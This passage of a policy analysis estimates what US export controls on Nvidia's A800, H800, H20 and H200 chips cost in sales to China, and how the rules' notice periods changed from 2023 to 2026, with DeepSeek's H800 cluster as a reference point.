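The rules slowed Nvidia's growth but did not reduce its total sales. Kress said the company's forecast for the January quarter would have been higher without them (King, 2023, *Nvidia warns that sales to destinations like China*). There is no sign that Nvidia wrote off a large stock of A800s and H800s. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, rose from 74% to 76% in the quarter after the order.

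### What 25 days of sales were worth

At the normal rate, Nvidia's sales to the affected destinations would have been about $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion over the 25 days from 23 October to 16 November. That is 20–25% of its worldwide sales for a period of that length, at an average of $159 million a day.

Before the rule took effect, the order covered about a week of the October quarter and 18 days of the January quarter. The order therefore accounts for 18 of the January quarter's 91 lost selling days, or about a fifth, and the rule accounts for the other 73. The rule alone caused Nvidia's low sales to China in later quarters.

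The estimate is too high to the extent that it includes sales to other countries and sales of products that the order did not cover, such as the L40 and L4. It is also based on average sales in the October quarter, which may make it too low because Nvidia was growing quickly. At the January quarter's rate, the same calculation gives $1.0 billion to $1.3 billion.

A rush to fill the $5 billion of Chinese orders would have raised the figure further. But Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales came to only about $4 billion in 25 days at the October quarter's rate, and about $5 billion at the January quarter's. Nvidia would have had to send nearly all its output to China to fill all the orders in time.

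Nvidia could also have drawn on stock. It held $4.78 billion of inventory on 29 October, but that figure includes parts and unfinished goods for every product line, and only finished A800s, H800s and L40Ss would have helped. The order is unlikely to have stopped much more than $2 billion of deliveries, because even that amount would have been about twice the normal rate and equal to half of Nvidia's worldwide data-centre sales for the period.

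### The chips that Chinese developers already had

Chinese companies had been buying these chips for much longer than 25 days. Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the four quarters to October 2023 was about $32.7 billion. If the affected destinations accounted for 20–25% of that revenue throughout, they bought $6.5 billion to $8.2 billion of Nvidia's data-centre products that year, and 25 more days at the normal rate would have added about 12%.

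The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on a cluster of 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Nvidia could sell the H800 freely in China only from March to October 2023, so DeepSeek most likely bought its chips in those seven months.

Training DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days if the whole cluster ran without a break. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which performed about as well or worse but needed 30.84 million hours on the superior H100. Some observers doubt DeepSeek's numbers, and the total leaves out earlier research and trial runs. Still, the gap is so wide that much of it probably reflects better methods. For example, V3 uses only part of its network for each piece of text and does many of its calculations with lower-precision numbers.

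DeepSeek's engineers also found ways around the H800's slow links. They scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating and spent almost no time waiting. They also avoided tensor parallelism, a common technique that splits single calculations across several chips and needs very frequent exchanges. This supports the decision by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to drop the data-rate test in 2023, since a skilled team could largely overcome slow links with software.

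The controls may have held DeepSeek back despite its success. Its chief executive said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". He had an interest in explaining why DeepSeek had fewer chips than its American rivals, but the remark fits the company's great effort to save computing power. The H800s already in China let developers keep training strong models for at least a year after the cut-off, so the rule could only slow them gradually, as they came to need more chips than they had.

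DeepSeek's cluster also gives an idea of how much the order kept out of China. At an assumed price of $30,000 per H800, $0.8 billion to $1.0 billion would have bought about 27,000 to 33,000 chips, enough for 13 to 16 clusters the size of DeepSeek's. This estimate is generous because some of the money came from other countries and paid for other products. Even half as many chips would have been valuable to a company like DeepSeek, but they would have added only modestly to what China's largest technology companies had already bought.

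### The H20

Nvidia responded to the rule by designing new chips for China, as it had in 2022. King reported that Kress said in November 2023 that the chips would arrive within months, but too late to help that quarter's results. By February 2024 Nvidia was sending samples to Chinese customers, according to the South China Morning Post's *Tech war*.

The H20 was the most important of the new chips. It performs 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. Nvidia spread this performance over a chip as large as the H100, so its performance density is only about 2.9. The rules control a chip with this TPP only if its density is at least 3.2, so the H20 needed neither a licence nor advance notice to BIS.

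Nvidia had slowed the A800's links while keeping its computing power, but for the H20 it cut computing power and kept the links fast. The H20 has about a fifth of the H800 card's computing power, but its links run at 900 gigabytes per second, more than twice as fast as the H800 card's, and it has very fast memory. This made it poorly suited to training large models but good for running them, because a model generating text often spends more time fetching data from memory than calculating.

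### Notice in the controls of 2025 and 2026

The US government has not settled on a standard notice period since 2023.

| Control | Announced | Time before companies had to comply |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | 120 days from publication |
| Licence requirement for the H20 | April 2025 | None |
| Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | None, with temporary relief for some companies |
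| Remote-access rule | November 2026 | Three days from filing, or 90 days from the effective date for existing services |

The AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS never enforced, had the longest delay. It would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The rule formally took effect on 13 January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, but exporters did not have to comply until 120 days after its publication, as Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explained. In May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The delay had given companies time to prepare, but also let opponents persuade a new government.

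Some companies may have thought that this decision also suspended older requirements. On 31 May 2026 BIS issued guidance to correct this, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*. The October 2023 requirement for a licence to supply Chinese-headquartered companies outside China was still fully in force.

Of the later US controls, the H20 order most closely resembled the October 2023 order. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 to China, and on 14 April it said the requirement would last indefinitely. The government cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The order also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, so data rates again affected whether a chip needed a licence, 18 months after BIS had removed them from the general rule. AMD disclosed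 a similar requirement for its own China chip, the MI308, that week.

The H20 restriction had no published effective date to bring forward, and Nvidia had even less warning than in 2023. The company took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments it no longer expected to use, whereas in 2023 it had reported no meaningful financial effect. In 2023 it could make H100s for other customers instead, but few buyers outside China wanted a chip as slow as the H20. Any ban would have caused some of this loss, but a delay would have let Nvidia sell more of its stock first.

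In July Nvidia said that the US government had assured it of licences for the H20. The earlier order had imposed large costs without notice, for a policy that lasted only three months. The reversal did little to restore Nvidia's sales, because the Chinese authorities were by then discouraging companies from buying the chip.

BIS also made a general rule effective immediately. On 29 September 2025, it extended the restrictions on companies on the Entity List and some other lists to any business at least half owned by listed companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% “Affiliates Rule”* (2025) described the temporary relief as narrow, covering certain companies in allied countries and certain joint ventures until 28 November. The government suspended the rule that November as part of a trade truce with China.

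The November 2026 rule addresses a gap BIS left in 2023, when Chinese companies could still rent computing power in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) said it wanted to prevent companies from using remote access to get around the limits on physical shipments. An exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or another country under a US arms embargo. This threshold equals about 1,000 H800 cards, less than half of the cluster DeepSeek used for V3. The rule also adds licence requirements for chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers likely routes for diversion.

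The rule applied to new shipments from 19 November, but data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Goods already on their way have a conditional 30-day exemption, which the October 2023 chip rule lacked. BIS left little time for a rush of new exports but did not immediately cut off existing services. Data-centre operators still face some uncertainty about whether their earlier remote-access arrangements were legal, because Morrison Foerster considers BIS's statements on the question contestable.

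### Whether China can buy the five chips now

As of December 2026, exporters still need a licence to sell any of the five chips at issue in October 2023 to China, but refusal is no longer expected in every case. In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, to approved Chinese customers. BIS published the new licensing policy on 15 January 2026, so companies had about five weeks' notice of the relaxation, more than the 30 days originally promised for the 2023 restrictions.

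Under this policy, according to Compute Law Blog, BIS decides case by case on chips shipped directly from the United States to China if they have a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. All five chips are well below both limits, based on Nvidia's published specifications. The fastest version of the H100 has a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 3,350 gigabytes per second.

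Under the conditions published in the Federal Register (2026), an independent laboratory must test every shipment before it leaves the United States, and the buyer must screen its remote users. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the H200, so the chips must first enter the United States, where the government charges a 25% tariff on them. Shipments of a product to China also may not exceed half the amount shipped to customers for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026). This limit probably rules out significant sales of the A800 and H800, because Nvidia designed them for China and had little reason to sell them in the United States.

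Beijing has since become as much of an obstacle to H200 sales as Washington. In July 2026 the US commerce official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that "very few" H200s had reached mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, under Chinese import licences granted case by case. The US licences allowed each company up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

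Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). This was not far below what China and the other affected destinations had bought in a quarter before the 2023 rule. But Nvidia had grown so much that these sales made up only about 2% of its $107.6 billion data-centre revenue.

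Reuters also reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong and that Beijing had not yet let them into the mainland. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales. If the $2.4 billion had paid for all of them, each would have cost only $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Either Nvidia had not yet counted most of these chips as sold, or the reported number is too high.

On 17 November 2026 Kress, by then also Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper data-centre products to China and had included none in its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. The Hopper generation includes the H100, H800 and H200. The A100, A800 and L40S belong to other generations, but Beijing has little reason to admit these older or weaker chips while it restricts imports of the H200.
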